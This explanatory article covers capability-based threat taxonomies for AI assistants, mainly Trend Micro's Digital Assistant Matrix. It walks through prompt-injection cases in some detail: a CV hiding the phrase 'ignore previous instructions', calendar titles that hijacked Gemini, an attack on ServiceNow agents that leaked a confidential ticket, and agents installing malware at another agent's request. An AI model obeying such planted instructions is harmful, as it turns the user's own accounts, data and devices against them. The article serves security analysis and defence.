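# Capability-based threat taxonomies for AI digital assistants

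## What is a capability-based threat taxonomy?

A capability-based threat taxonomy classifies the harms that someone could do through an AI system by what the system can do. An analyst grades the system's abilities (how far it can act alone, how much it remembers about its user, which other services it can reach) and infers from the grades which attacks are possible. The fullest such scheme for digital assistants, the successors of Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, is the Digital Assistant Matrix. Ciancaglini, Gariuolo and colleagues (2024) of the security company Trend Micro set it out in *AI Assistants in the Future*.

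### Chatbots, digital assistants and agents

A digital assistant is AI software that understands natural language, knows something about its user and can carry out tasks through other services. A chatbot also understands natural language and can reply, but it knows little about its user and can carry out few tasks through other services. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the steps as a loop in which the system perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

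Suppose someone wants a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights. A chatbot lists booking sites or explains how to book, and she makes the booking herself. A digital assistant finds the dates in her calendar, takes into account that she likes quiet streets, checks which hotels have rooms, asks her to pick one and fills in the form. An agent could make the same booking without any connection to the traveller. A company's travel system sends it an instruction (one room, Lisbon, under 150 euros). The agent finds the first hotel full, tries another, and stops when it receives a confirmation. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe similar steps for booking a restaurant table in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*.

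In practice the three overlap a good deal. Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an agent that converses with its user in ordinary language and plans and carries out actions on the user's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists ChatGPT Agent under "chat applications with agentic tools", a category that covers 12 of its 30 systems. CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes in *Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no universally accepted definition of an AI agent, and that an OECD report of February 2026 found around ten competing ones.

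Ciancaglini and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the user's point of view. They grade the system as one assistant, because that is what the user sees, even if several agents work on a request in the background. This keeps the grading simple, but attacks on the traffic between those agents have no obvious place in the taxonomy.

### Some security vocabulary

Security specialists use some ordinary words in fixed senses, which the hotel booking can illustrate. A threat is a way an attacker or a failure could cause harm. For example, someone might get the assistant to pay for a room that does not exist. A vulnerability is a weakness that leaves the system open to the threat. The assistant might, for instance, pay any site that looks like a hotel's without checking who runs it. CISA's *Explore Terms*, the US cybersecurity agency's glossary, defines the attack surface as the set of ways in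 which an adversary can get into a system and potentially cause damage. For the assistant, this includes every web page it reads, every email and every add-on, so each new connection makes the surface larger.

Designers produce a threat model by working through these matters for a particular system. In Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, they first identify the system's purpose and what in it has value (here, the card number and the calendar). They then draw how data moves between the parts and mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between areas that deserve different amounts of trust. A hotel's web page lies on one side of such a boundary and the user's mailbox on the other. After these steps, they ask what an attacker could do at each point.

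A permission, or privilege, is a right that someone grants to a person or program to use something otherwise off limits. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *least privilege* as the principle of restricting each user or process to the minimum privileges necessary for its assigned tasks. An assistant that books hotels needs permission to read the calendar and spend up to some limit, but not to delete email.

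In a capability-based taxonomy, a capability is something the assistant is able to do. It is easily confused with a permission, which is something a person has allowed the assistant to do. For example, an assistant that can handle payments makes no payments until its user connects a card. Security writers often use "capability" to mean what an attacker can do, as in the phrase "capability and intent", but here the word refers to the assistant's abilities.

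### Prompt injection

Much of the worry about assistants comes from their language models' vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack in which someone inserts instructions into the prompt (the text an application gives its model) and the model follows them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a fairly harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the document to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

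If the model complies, the candidate has carried out an indirect prompt injection. He never had access to the recruiter's system and only wrote text that the system would later read. The injection would have been direct if he had typed the same sentence into a chat window on the recruiter's site.

Older software is vulnerable to similar-looking attacks that engineers know how to stop. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so it can never treat the surname as a command. A language model has no such separation. The application joins its own instructions and the CV into one text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. Developers can label the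 CV as data, or train the model to prioritise instructions from the proper place. David C explains that these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. They make the attack harder, but he thinks developers may never eliminate it as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with more authority than the attacker, who can talk it into using that authority for him. The possible harm depends on what the deputy has authority over. The worst the recruiter's model can do is grant an undeserved interview. If the same model is connected to tools, meaning functions or outside services it can call, such as a mailbox or a payment account, the worst case becomes whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

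Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista discussed a remedy that David C finds attractively simple. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This applies the principle of least privilege from moment to moment, so an assistant would lose access to the mailbox while it read a stranger's web page. The rule is hard to apply to an assistant that books hotels, because it has to read strangers' web pages and then spend money based on them.

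### Three ways to sort threats

The oldest way to sort threats is by the attacker's technique. A catalogue of this kind has entries for typosquatting (registering a web address that differs by a letter or so from a well-known one), SQL injection and, more recently, prompt injection. It helps a defender who has just seen an attack and wants to know its name and the usual remedies. But such catalogues are based mostly on attacks that people have already carried out or demonstrated, so they are less useful for an assistant that nobody has built yet.

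Another approach is to examine the system component by component. In STRIDE, a common method of this type, the analyst checks each element of a data-flow diagram against six categories of threat, whose initials give the method its name.

| Category | What it means, according to Microsoft | What it might look like in a hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making false identity claims | A fraudster's site passes for the hotel's own |
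| Tampering | Unauthorized data modification | Someone alters the dates between the assistant and the booking site |
| Repudiation | Performing actions and then denying them | The hotel denies having accepted the booking, and no record settles it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | The traveller's passport number reaches an advertiser |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of requests keeps the booking site from answering |
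| Elevation of privilege | Gaining unauthorized privileges | An add-on with permission only to search for rooms manages to pay for one |

Microsoft recommends STRIDE to novices, who might otherwise overlook a whole category of threat, and warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) argue in *ASTRIDE* that the six categories do not capture attacks specific to AI agents. They add a seventh, A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which covers prompt injection, unsafe tool use and attacks that subvert a model's reasoning. A better objection is that the names of the six categories would not lead a newcomer to look for prompt injection, even though an analyst could probably make it fit under tampering or elevation of privilege.

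STRIDE is also hard to apply in practice for anyone outside the company that makes the assistant. It requires a diagram of the components, which outsiders seldom have, though they can see what the assistant does.

A capability-based threat taxonomy sorts attacks by the abilities an assistant must have before they will work. In confusable-deputy attacks, the attacker uses the assistant's own powers, so he is limited to what the assistant can do. Nobody can steal money through an assistant that has no way to pay, or extract a medical history from one that keeps no record of its user. An analyst can therefore list the abilities each attack requires. If the analyst can also estimate roughly the order in which assistants will acquire those abilities, the list becomes a forecast of attacks. Ciancaglini and colleagues reason this way, and think it inevitable that growing capabilities will expose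 users to attacks that were impossible against assistants when they wrote. Gabriel and colleagues, writing about ethics, similarly hold that more autonomous assistants create more scope for accidents from misread instructions and for serious misuse.

Gabriel and colleagues define assistants by function, meaning what their developers intend them to do, rather than by capability. They argue that a sales assistant is someone who is supposed to recommend products, whether or not he is any good at it. Their definition also lets them describe an assistant that goes wrong as a malfunctioning assistant, whereas a capability-based definition might imply that it was not an assistant at all. Defining assistants by function seems right for ethics, but a security analysis should start from capability, because an attacker doesn't care what the software is for. If a program meant only to summarise email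 also holds the credentials to send it, the analysis should cover sending email.

However, attacks do not follow from abilities as surely as "inevitable" suggests. An assistant must be able to pay before anyone can steal through it, but that ability is far from enough. The theft also requires someone who wants to steal, a way in, and no control (a safeguard that makes the attack less likely or less harmful) that stops it. A forecast of abilities can therefore show when an attack first becomes possible, but not whether it will happen.

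A new ability does not always bring a new attack. Some of the threats that Ciancaglini and colleagues describe work against any assistant and only become more serious as assistants develop. For example, an attacker can make the assistant announce that Amazon has requested the user's permission for something. This attack is more likely to succeed as users come to trust their assistants, and it does more damage once assistants manage money. Another threat depends on the assistant lacking an ability. A compromised assistant invents a problem with a past purchase and asks the user for financial details, which it would not need to do if it had the authority to make payments itself.

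In *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, Trend Micro's researchers later applied the matrix to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can work through long tasks without asking for approval. They concluded that it amplifies existing categories of risk but introduces no new ones. They also found that its capabilities are largely on a par with those of ChatGPT Agent, and attributed the difference in danger mainly to OpenClaw's users, who can grant it any permissions they like.

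### The Digital Assistant Matrix

Vincenzo Ciancaglini, Salvatore Gariuolo, Stephen Hilt, Robert McArdle and Rainer Vosseler published the matrix on 6 December 2024. It is a table of capabilities in three categories, with a scale of numbered levels for each capability. User-perceived capabilities are those that the user notices as the assistant's power to get things done, such as agency, the ability to decide what to do in pursuit of a goal. Interaction capabilities concern how the user and assistant communicate, for instance by speech or images. Intrinsic capabilities are part of the assistant's inner workings, such as planning, knowledge of the user and links to other services. Ciancaglini and his colleagues propose using the table to track how assistants evolve, to compare products on the same terms, and as a "virtual bill of materials", a list of what a threat needs before it becomes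 possible. They add that this list in a way supplies a timeline of when to expect specific attacks, but it gives only the requirements, and estimating dates takes a separate judgement about how fast assistants will improve.

In later articles, Trend Micro calls the table the Digital Assistant Framework. The company has also revised the agency scale since 2024, as it explains in *The Silent Leap*. Some of these articles carry the name TrendAI, which the company gave its enterprise security business in March 2026 (Trend Micro, 2026).

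That business sells protection against the threats the matrix describes. *TrendAI™ Secures the OpenClaw-Driven AI Era* (2026), published a day after the renaming, announced a product for supervising AI agents, and the OpenClaw analysis ends with several paragraphs on how the company's software can help. The company therefore gains when customers take the threats seriously. This does not make the matrix wrong, but the company's publications are good evidence of what the matrix contains and much poorer evidence of how often the attacks succeed.

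## Which capabilities are graded, and on what scales?

Ciancaglini and colleagues grade an assistant on ten scales. Three cover user-perceived capabilities (A), four cover interaction capabilities (B) and three cover intrinsic capabilities (C). A code such as A1.3 means level 3 on scale A1, agency. Some scales start at 0, for an assistant that lacks the ability, and others at 1.

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level |
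|---|---|---|
| A1 Agency | 0: only answers questions | 4: acts for the user without supervision |
| A2 Task complexity | 1: gives scripted answers in a fixed domain | 6: replaces the whole software platform of a phone |
| A3 Required mental shift | 1: the user is willing to listen to it | 5: the user lets it take actions for which she is legally liable |
| B1 Conversational complexity | 0: cannot hold a conversation | 5: starts conversations for purely social reasons |
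| B2 Input multimodality | 1: takes in text only | 7: reads brain signals |
| B3 Output multimodality | 0: gives no output | 5: lays information over the user's live view of the world |
| B4 Ubiquity | 1: stays in one place, like a speaker on a shelf | 4: joins the user's flow of thought through a brain-machine interface |
| C1 Planning and logical reasoning | 0: does no reasoning | 6: finds out which new fields a task requires, learns them and plans with them |
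| C2 User knowledge | 0: retains nothing about the user | 4: works out things the user does not know about herself |
| C3 Ecosystem integration | 0: has no access to outside information | 4: finds new services and starts using them by itself |

These codes date from December 2024. Trend Micro's researchers later split agency in two and placed a separate autonomy scale second, which moved task complexity to A3 and required mental shift to A4. "A3" therefore means different things in the original article and in TrendAI's *The Silent Leap*.

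Four of the scales matter most for security. Ecosystem integration largely determines how an attacker's text can reach the assistant, and user knowledge determines much of what he can steal. Agency and task complexity limit what he can make the assistant do.

### Agency

At level 0 the assistant only provides information. At level 1 every action it can take corresponds to one command, such as "set an alarm for 8:30AM". At level 2 a single command can start several actions; for example, "good night" lowers the shades and turns off the lights. At level 3 the assistant can suggest a goal and actions to reach it, but waits for the user to confirm them. At level 4 it decides and acts without supervision.

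Even at level 0 an attacker can do some harm, though only through what the user reads or hears. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations to their own test accounts, with instructions to Google's Gemini assistant hidden in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini processed the titles along with the rest of the calendar. One title led it to read out an invented medical diagnosis followed by abuse, and another led it to recommend an investment, with a link. Both attacks needed only Gemini's ability to answer questions, though it can do much more. The second also depends on the user believing the advice and clicking the link.

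From level 1 on, the attacker can cause an action without persuading the user of anything. Nassi and colleagues used a similar invitation to make Gemini delete a random appointment from the calendar. At level 2, one hidden instruction can trigger a whole routine, so the attacker achieves more with the same effort.

Level 3 may be harder to exploit than level 2, even though the assistant is more capable, because a person now has to approve its plan. That check seems to help a good deal. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni attacked Now Assist, the AI platform of the business-software company ServiceNow, and reported that his attacks succeeded only when the tools ran fully autonomously. Google also added more confirmations for sensitive actions after Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks. The person is the weak point, because a user who is asked for approval thirty times a day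 may well stop reading the requests, which TrendAI calls consent fatigue.

At Level 4, nobody reviews the assistant's actions before they take effect. An attacker no longer has to make a harmful plan look harmless, and the user may not notice for some time that anything has gone wrong. Without that review, an error can do the same damage as an attack.

### Task complexity

Agency is how far the assistant decides for itself, and task complexity is how much of a job it can do. An assistant that could handle everything a hotel app handles, but asked its user before every step, would score high on task complexity without reaching the top of the agency scale.

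Ciancaglini and colleagues explain the scale using the example of booking a hotel. The middle column below gives their descriptions, and the last column adds what each level would offer an attacker who has gained influence over the assistant.

| Level | What the assistant does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Scripted answers | Returns a list of links to booking services | A place on the list for a fraudulent site |
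| 2: Instructional | Explains how to book, but cannot act on the explanation | Instructions that the user carries out herself, such as paying a deposit into the wrong account |
| 3: Autonomous actions | Checks which hotels have rooms | The dates and destination of the trip, if the query goes to a site he controls |
| 4: Single app replacement | Completes the search and the booking, then handles reminders, check-in and rebooking | Real bookings and cancellations, and use of the payment method behind them |
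| 5: Multi app replacement | Plans the trip: finds hotels near the best-rated sights, books rooms and restaurants, adds up the costs | A route from one service into another |
| 6: OS replacement | Takes over from the phone's own platform, so that the hotel is one job among all the others | Potentially everything the user does on the phone |

The step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from 0 to 1 in agency, because after it the assistant can do damage that the user previously had to do herself, and some of that damage is hard to undo. TrendAI lists deleted files, emails to the wrong person and unwanted orders among the consequences for an assistant that performs complex tasks.

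Because a Level 5 assistant works across apps, a malicious calendar entry that would otherwise affect only the calendar can cause harm elsewhere. Nassi and colleagues placed an instruction in a calendar title and got Gemini to open the windows in a flat. They rated the danger as severe for safety, because a burglar might climb in, and critical for privacy. They gave lower ratings on both scales to switching on a boiler by the same method. On Android phones, they also had the assistant launch other applications. A browser sent a request to the attacker's server, which can reveal the user's location, and Zoom streamed video of the user into the attacker's meeting.

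Gemini did not replace the phone's operating system in these experiments, so they do not demonstrate level 6. But they make it fairly clear why level 6 would appeal to an attacker, who could use the permissions of every installed app without breaking into any of them.

### User knowledge

An assistant at level 0 retains nothing about its user after it answers. At level 1 it stores static facts, typically settings such as language and location. At level 2 it learns the user's habits and preferences from their interactions. Level 3 adds information about the user's associates and the user's place in social groups. At level 4 the assistant derives facts that the user doesn't know, as when a fitness band detects a heart condition before its wearer is aware of it.

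The border between levels 2 and 3 depends on what the assistant keeps. TrendAI's *CES 2025* (2025) applied the matrix to three products from that year's consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, including Bee, a wearable assistant that listens continuously. Bee inevitably picks up information about the people around its user, but the paper placed it at level 2 because level 3 requires keeping that information.

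An attacker who breaks into a level 0 assistant gets little beyond the current conversation. Level 1 also reveals where the user lives and which language to write to them in, which is useful for fraud but available from many other sources. Level 2 data is much more valuable because it may reveal when the user is usually out, where they shop and which airline they fly with. In discussing Delta's travel assistant, TrendAI points out that stolen travel details would make even an ordinary phishing email more believable.

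At level 3, the theft affects people who may never have used the assistant or agreed to let it hold information about them. The attacker can use the stolen information to pose as one of the user's friends, or to approach her friends in her name. At level 4, the stolen information can include facts the user doesn't know, so she cannot take care to protect them. If someone claiming to be from a clinic quotes real readings from her fitness data, she has little reason to doubt the diagnosis that follows.

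Ciancaglini and colleagues list thirteen kinds of personal data that assistants may hold, including account credentials, insurance details, chat history and the name and address of the user's doctor. Several of these are more dangerous in combination. A doctor's name alone is of little use to a criminal, but with the user's insurance details and date of birth it is the start of a fairly good impersonation.

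Attackers can also write to an assistant's memory. Nassi and colleagues describe how an injected instruction can move from the current conversation into Gemini's saved information, so that one successful injection continues to affect later, unrelated sessions. Their example is an instruction to keep promoting a certain investment. They cite an earlier demonstration of this memory poisoning against Gemini's web version, which they did not repeat.

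The level alone is little guide to how long the assistant keeps what it learns, which matters if someone steals that data. Trend Micro gave OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent the same level for user knowledge, although OpenClaw has persistent memory and ChatGPT Agent typically works with the context of a single session.

### Ecosystem integration

At level 0 the assistant has no access to outside information. At level 1 it can reach some outside services, but only within a fixed domain or through a particular skill (an add-on that gives it a new function). At level 2 it chains several sources without help from outside software. For example, it can retrieve a list of hotels for certain dates, locate them on a map and then search for restaurants near each one. An assistant also reaches level 2 if it offers an API, an interface through which other programs can call it.

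At level 3, the assistant talks to other assistants, or to human staff such as a hotel's reservations desk, in ordinary language. At level 4, it consults a directory to find services it has never used. For example, if a user asks it to book a hotel and adds that she needs a taxi from the airport, it finds out whether a taxi service exists there, how to contact the service and how to pay.

For an attacker who relies on indirect prompt injection, this scale mostly measures how many channels can carry his text to the assistant. At level 0, he has to go through the user, for instance by persuading her to paste the text. Level 1 gives him one outside channel, which may be hard to exploit if a reputable company runs it. At level 2 there are several channels, and content from one may affect what the assistant does with the next. A false entry in a list of hotels, for example, determines which streets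 the assistant searches for restaurants. If the entry also contains an instruction, the assistant may carry it out with access to other accounts. A compromised assistant can also expose whatever the calendar, mailbox and logged-in websites contain.

An attacker who finds a poorly protected API can also call the assistant directly, without hiding anything in a document.

At Level 3, an attacker can hold a conversation. A hostile assistant can ask for a card number under a pretext, as a fraudulent caller would, and a request in natural language is harder to screen than a form with fixed fields. Trend Micro considers OpenClaw's ability to communicate with other agents particularly dangerous because the assistant also has a long memory. It could pass on what it has learned about its user to an agent that someone set up to collect that information.

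At level 4 the assistant chooses which services to use, so an attacker may only need to get a service listed in the directory it consults. TrendAI's *The Road to Agentic AI* describes a similar attack, "tool confusion", in which someone promotes a malicious tool in a repository until an agent selects it. The researchers had not yet seen a proper case, since systems at the time could not freely discover and select tools. Up to level 3 a user can know which services she has connected, but at level 4 she would have to learn about new ones from the assistant itself.

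### The other six scales

Required mental shift (A3) grades the user, as Ciancaglini and colleagues say. At level 1 she is willing to listen to the assistant, and at level 2 she follows its instructions without checking them. She then entrusts it with basic actions (level 3), payments (level 4) and actions for which she may be legally liable (level 5). The security risk starts at level 2, because a user who no longer checks the assistant's answers will not catch a manipulated one. Nassi and colleagues suspect that people would more readily type a password into a page recommended by Google's assistant than into one sent by text message. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users.

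Conversational complexity (B1) starts at level 0, where the assistant cannot converse. Level 1 is simple questions and answers, level 2 is conversation with memory and context, and level 3 is natural conversation with emotional content. At level 4 the assistant starts conversations itself for a purpose, and at level 5 it does so just to be sociable. Unrequested contact is one of the better warning signs of fraud, but users lose that warning sign when their assistant regularly starts conversations.

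The scale for input multimodality (B2) starts with text at level 1. Level 2 is speech that software converts to text, which loses the tone of voice. An assistant at level 3 handles images, video and audio for fairly basic tasks, and at level 4 it processes speech directly, including intonation. Level 5 has two variants, facial expressions (5A) and biometric signals such as heart rate (5B). Level 6 adds a real-time sense of position and depth, and level 7 is a brain-machine interface. Each new medium can carry an attacker's instructions. TrendAI thought it likely that a recorded or synthetic voice could make Bee, which is only at level 2, take actions its user never asked for.

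On the output scale (B3), an assistant may give no output (0), write text (1A), read text aloud (1B), produce pictures, audio and video (2), speak with natural intonation (3) or appear as a realistic human figure (4). At level 5 it places information over a live view of the surroundings, so someone who controlled it could falsely label a real object, such as a door. The better an assistant looks and sounds, the more a convincing imitation of it can achieve, because users have learned to trust its voice and face.

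Ubiquity (B4) measures how closely an assistant accompanies its user. It can stay in one place (1), be carried on a phone the user has to reach for (2), be worn on their body (3) or be connected to their thoughts (4). An assistant that is always present can collect much more information about the user's day. For Bee, the researchers considered stolen account details the most likely route of attack. A thief could use them to log into the companion app and read summaries of what the microphones had picked up, without attacking the device.

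Planning and logical reasoning (C1) starts at level 0, where there is no reasoning. Level 1 is comparable to a database query, and level 2 allows reliable inference over a step or two. At level 3 the assistant plans in one domain, as AlphaGo does in Go, and at level 4 it plans in several at once. At level 5 it learns new domains, and at level 6 it discovers which ones it needs. Trend Micro argues that the ability to plan and reason across unfamiliar domains makes an assistant more vulnerable to prompt injection, but independent tests do not clearly support this claim.

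*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 40 long computing tasks, with malicious instructions planted in places such as file names and program output. Between 3.2% and 41.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, but the correlation was weak (-0.28) and with 19 models it could easily be chance. Attacks succeeded more often against models that tended to take more steps (a correlation of about 0.50), but for any one model the length of the task made practically no difference, so *INFUSE* offers little support for the idea that a longer plan simply gives an attack more opportunities.

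Results from a public competition support the same conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. A model's family and training affected its resistance more than its raw capability did. C1 does not measure quite the same thing as raw capability or an exam score, so the claim could still hold for planning in particular. On current evidence, however, a high C1 level is a poor guide to how vulnerable an assistant is to injection.

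It is a better guide to what the attacker can ask for afterwards. In the Now Assist test, Costello's injected text allowed the agent that read it to look for other agents if it could not do the job alone. Such an instruction would achieve nothing in a system that can only look things up.

### One assistant, several agents

All ten scales apply to the assistant as a whole, because that is all the user sees. Gariuolo and Ciancaglini explain that behind the assistant, an orchestrator usually works out the goal and a plan, and the agents under it carry out the steps with their tools.

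A better argument for grading an assistant's agents together is that an attacker can gain their combined powers, as Costello's attack on Now Assist shows. He created a user account with few rights and used it to submit a help-desk ticket containing a hidden instruction. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent called a second one that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read them. An analyst who graded only the first agent would have found it almost harmless, whereas grading the assistant as a whole would have counted the powers of both agents.

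Costello described this as expected behaviour under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour, but ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the system was working as intended, and changed its documentation. The AI Agent Index lists the case as risk research, not as an incident.

The single-entity view can give a reasonable estimate of the worst outcome, but it is much less useful for preventing it because it hides the places where a defender could intervene. Costello recommends putting agents into separate teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' text cannot call on one that edits records. A defender could not derive this measure from a level for ecosystem integration. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators are unaware of the components that recruit the agents.

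Google's engineers had already built barriers of this kind into the Gemini assistants that Nassi and colleagues attacked. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's working context stayed private. The weak point was the link from the calendar agent to the orchestrator, which needed to see each agent's output to plan. The calendar agent passed on the poisoned event title as part of its normal output. The title contained instructions for the orchestrator to wait until the user said something like "thank you" and then call the home-control agent. When the user thanked the assistant, a window opened.

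The view from outside also hides how much one agent trusts another. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models command-line access and tried to get each to install malware. Seventeen complied when the request came directly from the attacker, and fifteen when it was in a document the agent retrieved. All eighteen complied when another agent passed on the request, including those that had refused it before. The researchers built the test systems themselves and used models available in July 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current products. The pattern should still worry defenders, because a tester who sees an assistant refuse a typed malicious request learns little about whether one of its agents would comply with the same request from another.

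Such instructions can also spread from one agent to another. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), subordinate agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them, and an attacker who has taken over one agent doesn't need access to the channels between agents. The compromised agent passes the instructions along in its ordinary messages.

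Trend Micro's later paper, *The Road to Agentic AI*, divides a system into four layers (data, orchestration, agents and the surrounding software) and records which of them an attacker must control for each attack. Some of these attacks would be hard to find with the matrix, which describes the assistant from the user's side. For example, an attacker can tamper with the system's stopping condition so that agents keep calling one another until the computing power runs out. An attacker can also have one agent feed false information to another. According to the paper, a defender has to inspect every message the agents exchange to detect the false information. The company that operates the assistant may be able to do that, but the user normally cannot.

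## How is such a taxonomy built, and how well made is the matrix?

Building a taxonomy means choosing which properties to record, dividing each one into steps and knowing when to stop. Researchers in information systems, the field that studies how people and organisations use computing, mostly follow a procedure that Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) published in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. The three had read 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies and counted 24 with no explicit method beyond the researchers' own sense of what was reasonable.

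### The standard procedure

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with two or more characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. In the matrix, the scales are the dimensions and the levels are the characteristics. The levels of each scale must therefore be mutually exclusive, so that no object fits two of them, and collectively exhaustive, so that every object fits at least one.

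The builder first chooses a meta-characteristic, a broad property from which all the others must follow. The choice depends on who will use the taxonomy. A taxonomy of computers for buyers who want processing power would record processor speed and memory, while one for buyers who care more about what a computer is like to use would record its interface and how many programs it can run at once.

The next step is to set the ending conditions, which determine when the work is finished. Some are easy to check. For example, the last round must have added no new dimension, and every characteristic must apply to at least one object. Others require judgement. The taxonomy should be concise, cover the whole field, distinguish objects well enough to be interesting, leave room for additions, and explain something about the objects without describing every detail. Nickerson and colleagues suggest five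 to nine dimensions as a possible test of conciseness.

The builder then works in rounds. Each round starts either from cases, by examining real objects and grouping their shared features, or from concepts, by thinking of a dimension and then looking for objects that fit it. Nickerson and colleagues demonstrated this on mobile applications, using how a user interacts with the application as their meta-characteristic.

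| Round | Worked from | What they considered | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cases | Voice calls, messaging, television | Whether the interaction is immediate or delayed; which way information flows |
| 2 | Cases | Five more applications, including navigation and advertising | A third direction of flow; whether the user makes a payment |
| 3 | Concepts | Some applications are open to anyone, others only to certain people | Public or private access |
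| 4 | Cases | Games, entertainment, social networking, communities | Whether the user feels part of a group |
| 5 | Concepts | An application may respond to where or who the user is | Use of location; use of identity |
| 6 | Cases | Auctions and financial services, distance education, ticketing | Nothing |

Nickerson and colleagues stopped there, with seven dimensions and 15 applications. The dimensions allow 192 combinations, so most were empty. The researchers treated these gaps as ideas for new products, such as an application for older people to report on their health to a group of friends. A security analyst can use gaps in much the same way, by asking what an attacker could do with a combination of abilities that no product has yet.

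The procedure does not guarantee a useful taxonomy, and Nickerson and colleagues concede that their only sufficient test is whether other people use the result. Many researchers follow the procedure loosely. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) examined 160 papers that built taxonomies. Of the 160, 77% used the 2013 method, but only 22% reported the process fully enough to meet all seven of the reviewers' transparency criteria.

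### A taxonomy of assistants from 137 papers

Preiß and Westner (2025), in *Towards a Taxonomy for Digital Assistant Technologies*, applied the procedure to digital assistants to sort out the field's terminology, which often uses one name for different things or several names for the same thing. For an earlier review, *Unraveling Jingle Jangle Fallacies in Digital Assistant Technologies* (2025), they had collected 137 papers following PRISMA, a published protocol for systematic reviews. The papers used 39 different terms, including more than 11 for Alexa and Siri alone.

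Preiß and Westner analysed 106 of these papers in three rounds, after which they judged that all their ending conditions held. Their taxonomy has 15 dimensions and 52 characteristics, grouped under AI technology, context, intelligence and interaction. They then classified 13 of the terms, which account for 77% of the literature they analysed. "Conversational agent" and "conversational AI agent" had identical characteristics. "Voice assistant" was a distinct category, because only voice assistants take speech as their sole input. ChatGPT, which most people call a chatbot, fitted better among the assistants.

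These taxonomies keep their characteristics mutually exclusive by adding one called "multiple" or "both" where a product might have several at once. An assistant that accepts typing and speech, for example, has "multiple" inputs. Every product then has exactly one value, but a reader can no longer tell from it which inputs the product accepts.

Their taxonomy also has weaknesses. Its fifteen dimensions are well over the suggested limit of nine. They also worked only from concepts, and acknowledge that interviews with developers could have led to different insights. Kundisch and colleagues recommend at least one conceptual and one empirical round.

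For a security analyst, the bigger problem is that the taxonomy has a dimension for who takes the initiative in a conversation, but none for whether the assistant can make payments or which accounts it can open. This isn't a flaw in a taxonomy of terms, but an analyst who wanted to know what a thief could do through an assistant would get more help from the matrix, even though its makers worked much less systematically.

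### How Trend Micro's researchers made the matrix

Ciancaglini and colleagues describe their method in a few sentences. They picked out the capabilities that distinguish assistants from similar software and that they expected to be important in future. They then devised levels for each capability, based partly on past and present products and partly on a short- to medium-term forecast. They report no literature search, no set of products examined before choosing the levels, and no ending condition. Nickerson and colleagues call this the intuitive approach. Ciancaglini and colleagues then demonstrated the finished matrix on older assistants such as Alexa, newer ones such as ChatGPT, and a fictional assistant from the Marvel films.

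Some of the forecast levels had no products in them. For example, no assistant on sale in December 2024 read its user's brain signals, the top level for input. Under the 2013 procedure, the builder must either find an object for an empty characteristic or delete it. Kundisch and colleagues allow an exception for characteristics that the builder derived from concepts and expects to see later, as long as the builder clearly identifies them. This exception suits the matrix, since a table without empty levels could help little in anticipating attacks on future assistants. But Ciancaglini and colleagues do not mark which levels they had observed and which they predicted, so a reader can't tell whether the order of two levels is based on history or a guess.

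They also say they wanted to compare assistants "in a repeatable manner". The obvious test would be to have two people grade the same products separately and see how often they agree, but the paper reports no such test. This omission is common. Kundisch and colleagues found an evaluation of any kind in only about a third of the papers they reviewed, and they recommend recruiting evaluators who had no part in building the taxonomy.

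### Levels that are not steps

A single number can describe an assistant's abilities only if each level includes the ones below it. The lower part of the agency scale works this way, since an assistant that can run a routine on one command can presumably also carry out a single action. The planning and logical reasoning scale does not, because AlphaGo, its example for level 3, only plays Go and could not answer the simple database-style queries of level 1.

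Input multimodality has the same problem, most visibly at levels 5A (facial expressions) and 5B (biometric signals). Neither level includes the other, so an assistant that reads both has no single code. The best defence of the shared number is that it is deliberate, because both abilities take the assistant beyond words to physical signs of how its user feels, and neither is more advanced. That is reasonable for tracking the technology's progress but less helpful for finding attacks, because falsifying a heart-rate reading requires access to different equipment from faking a facial expression.

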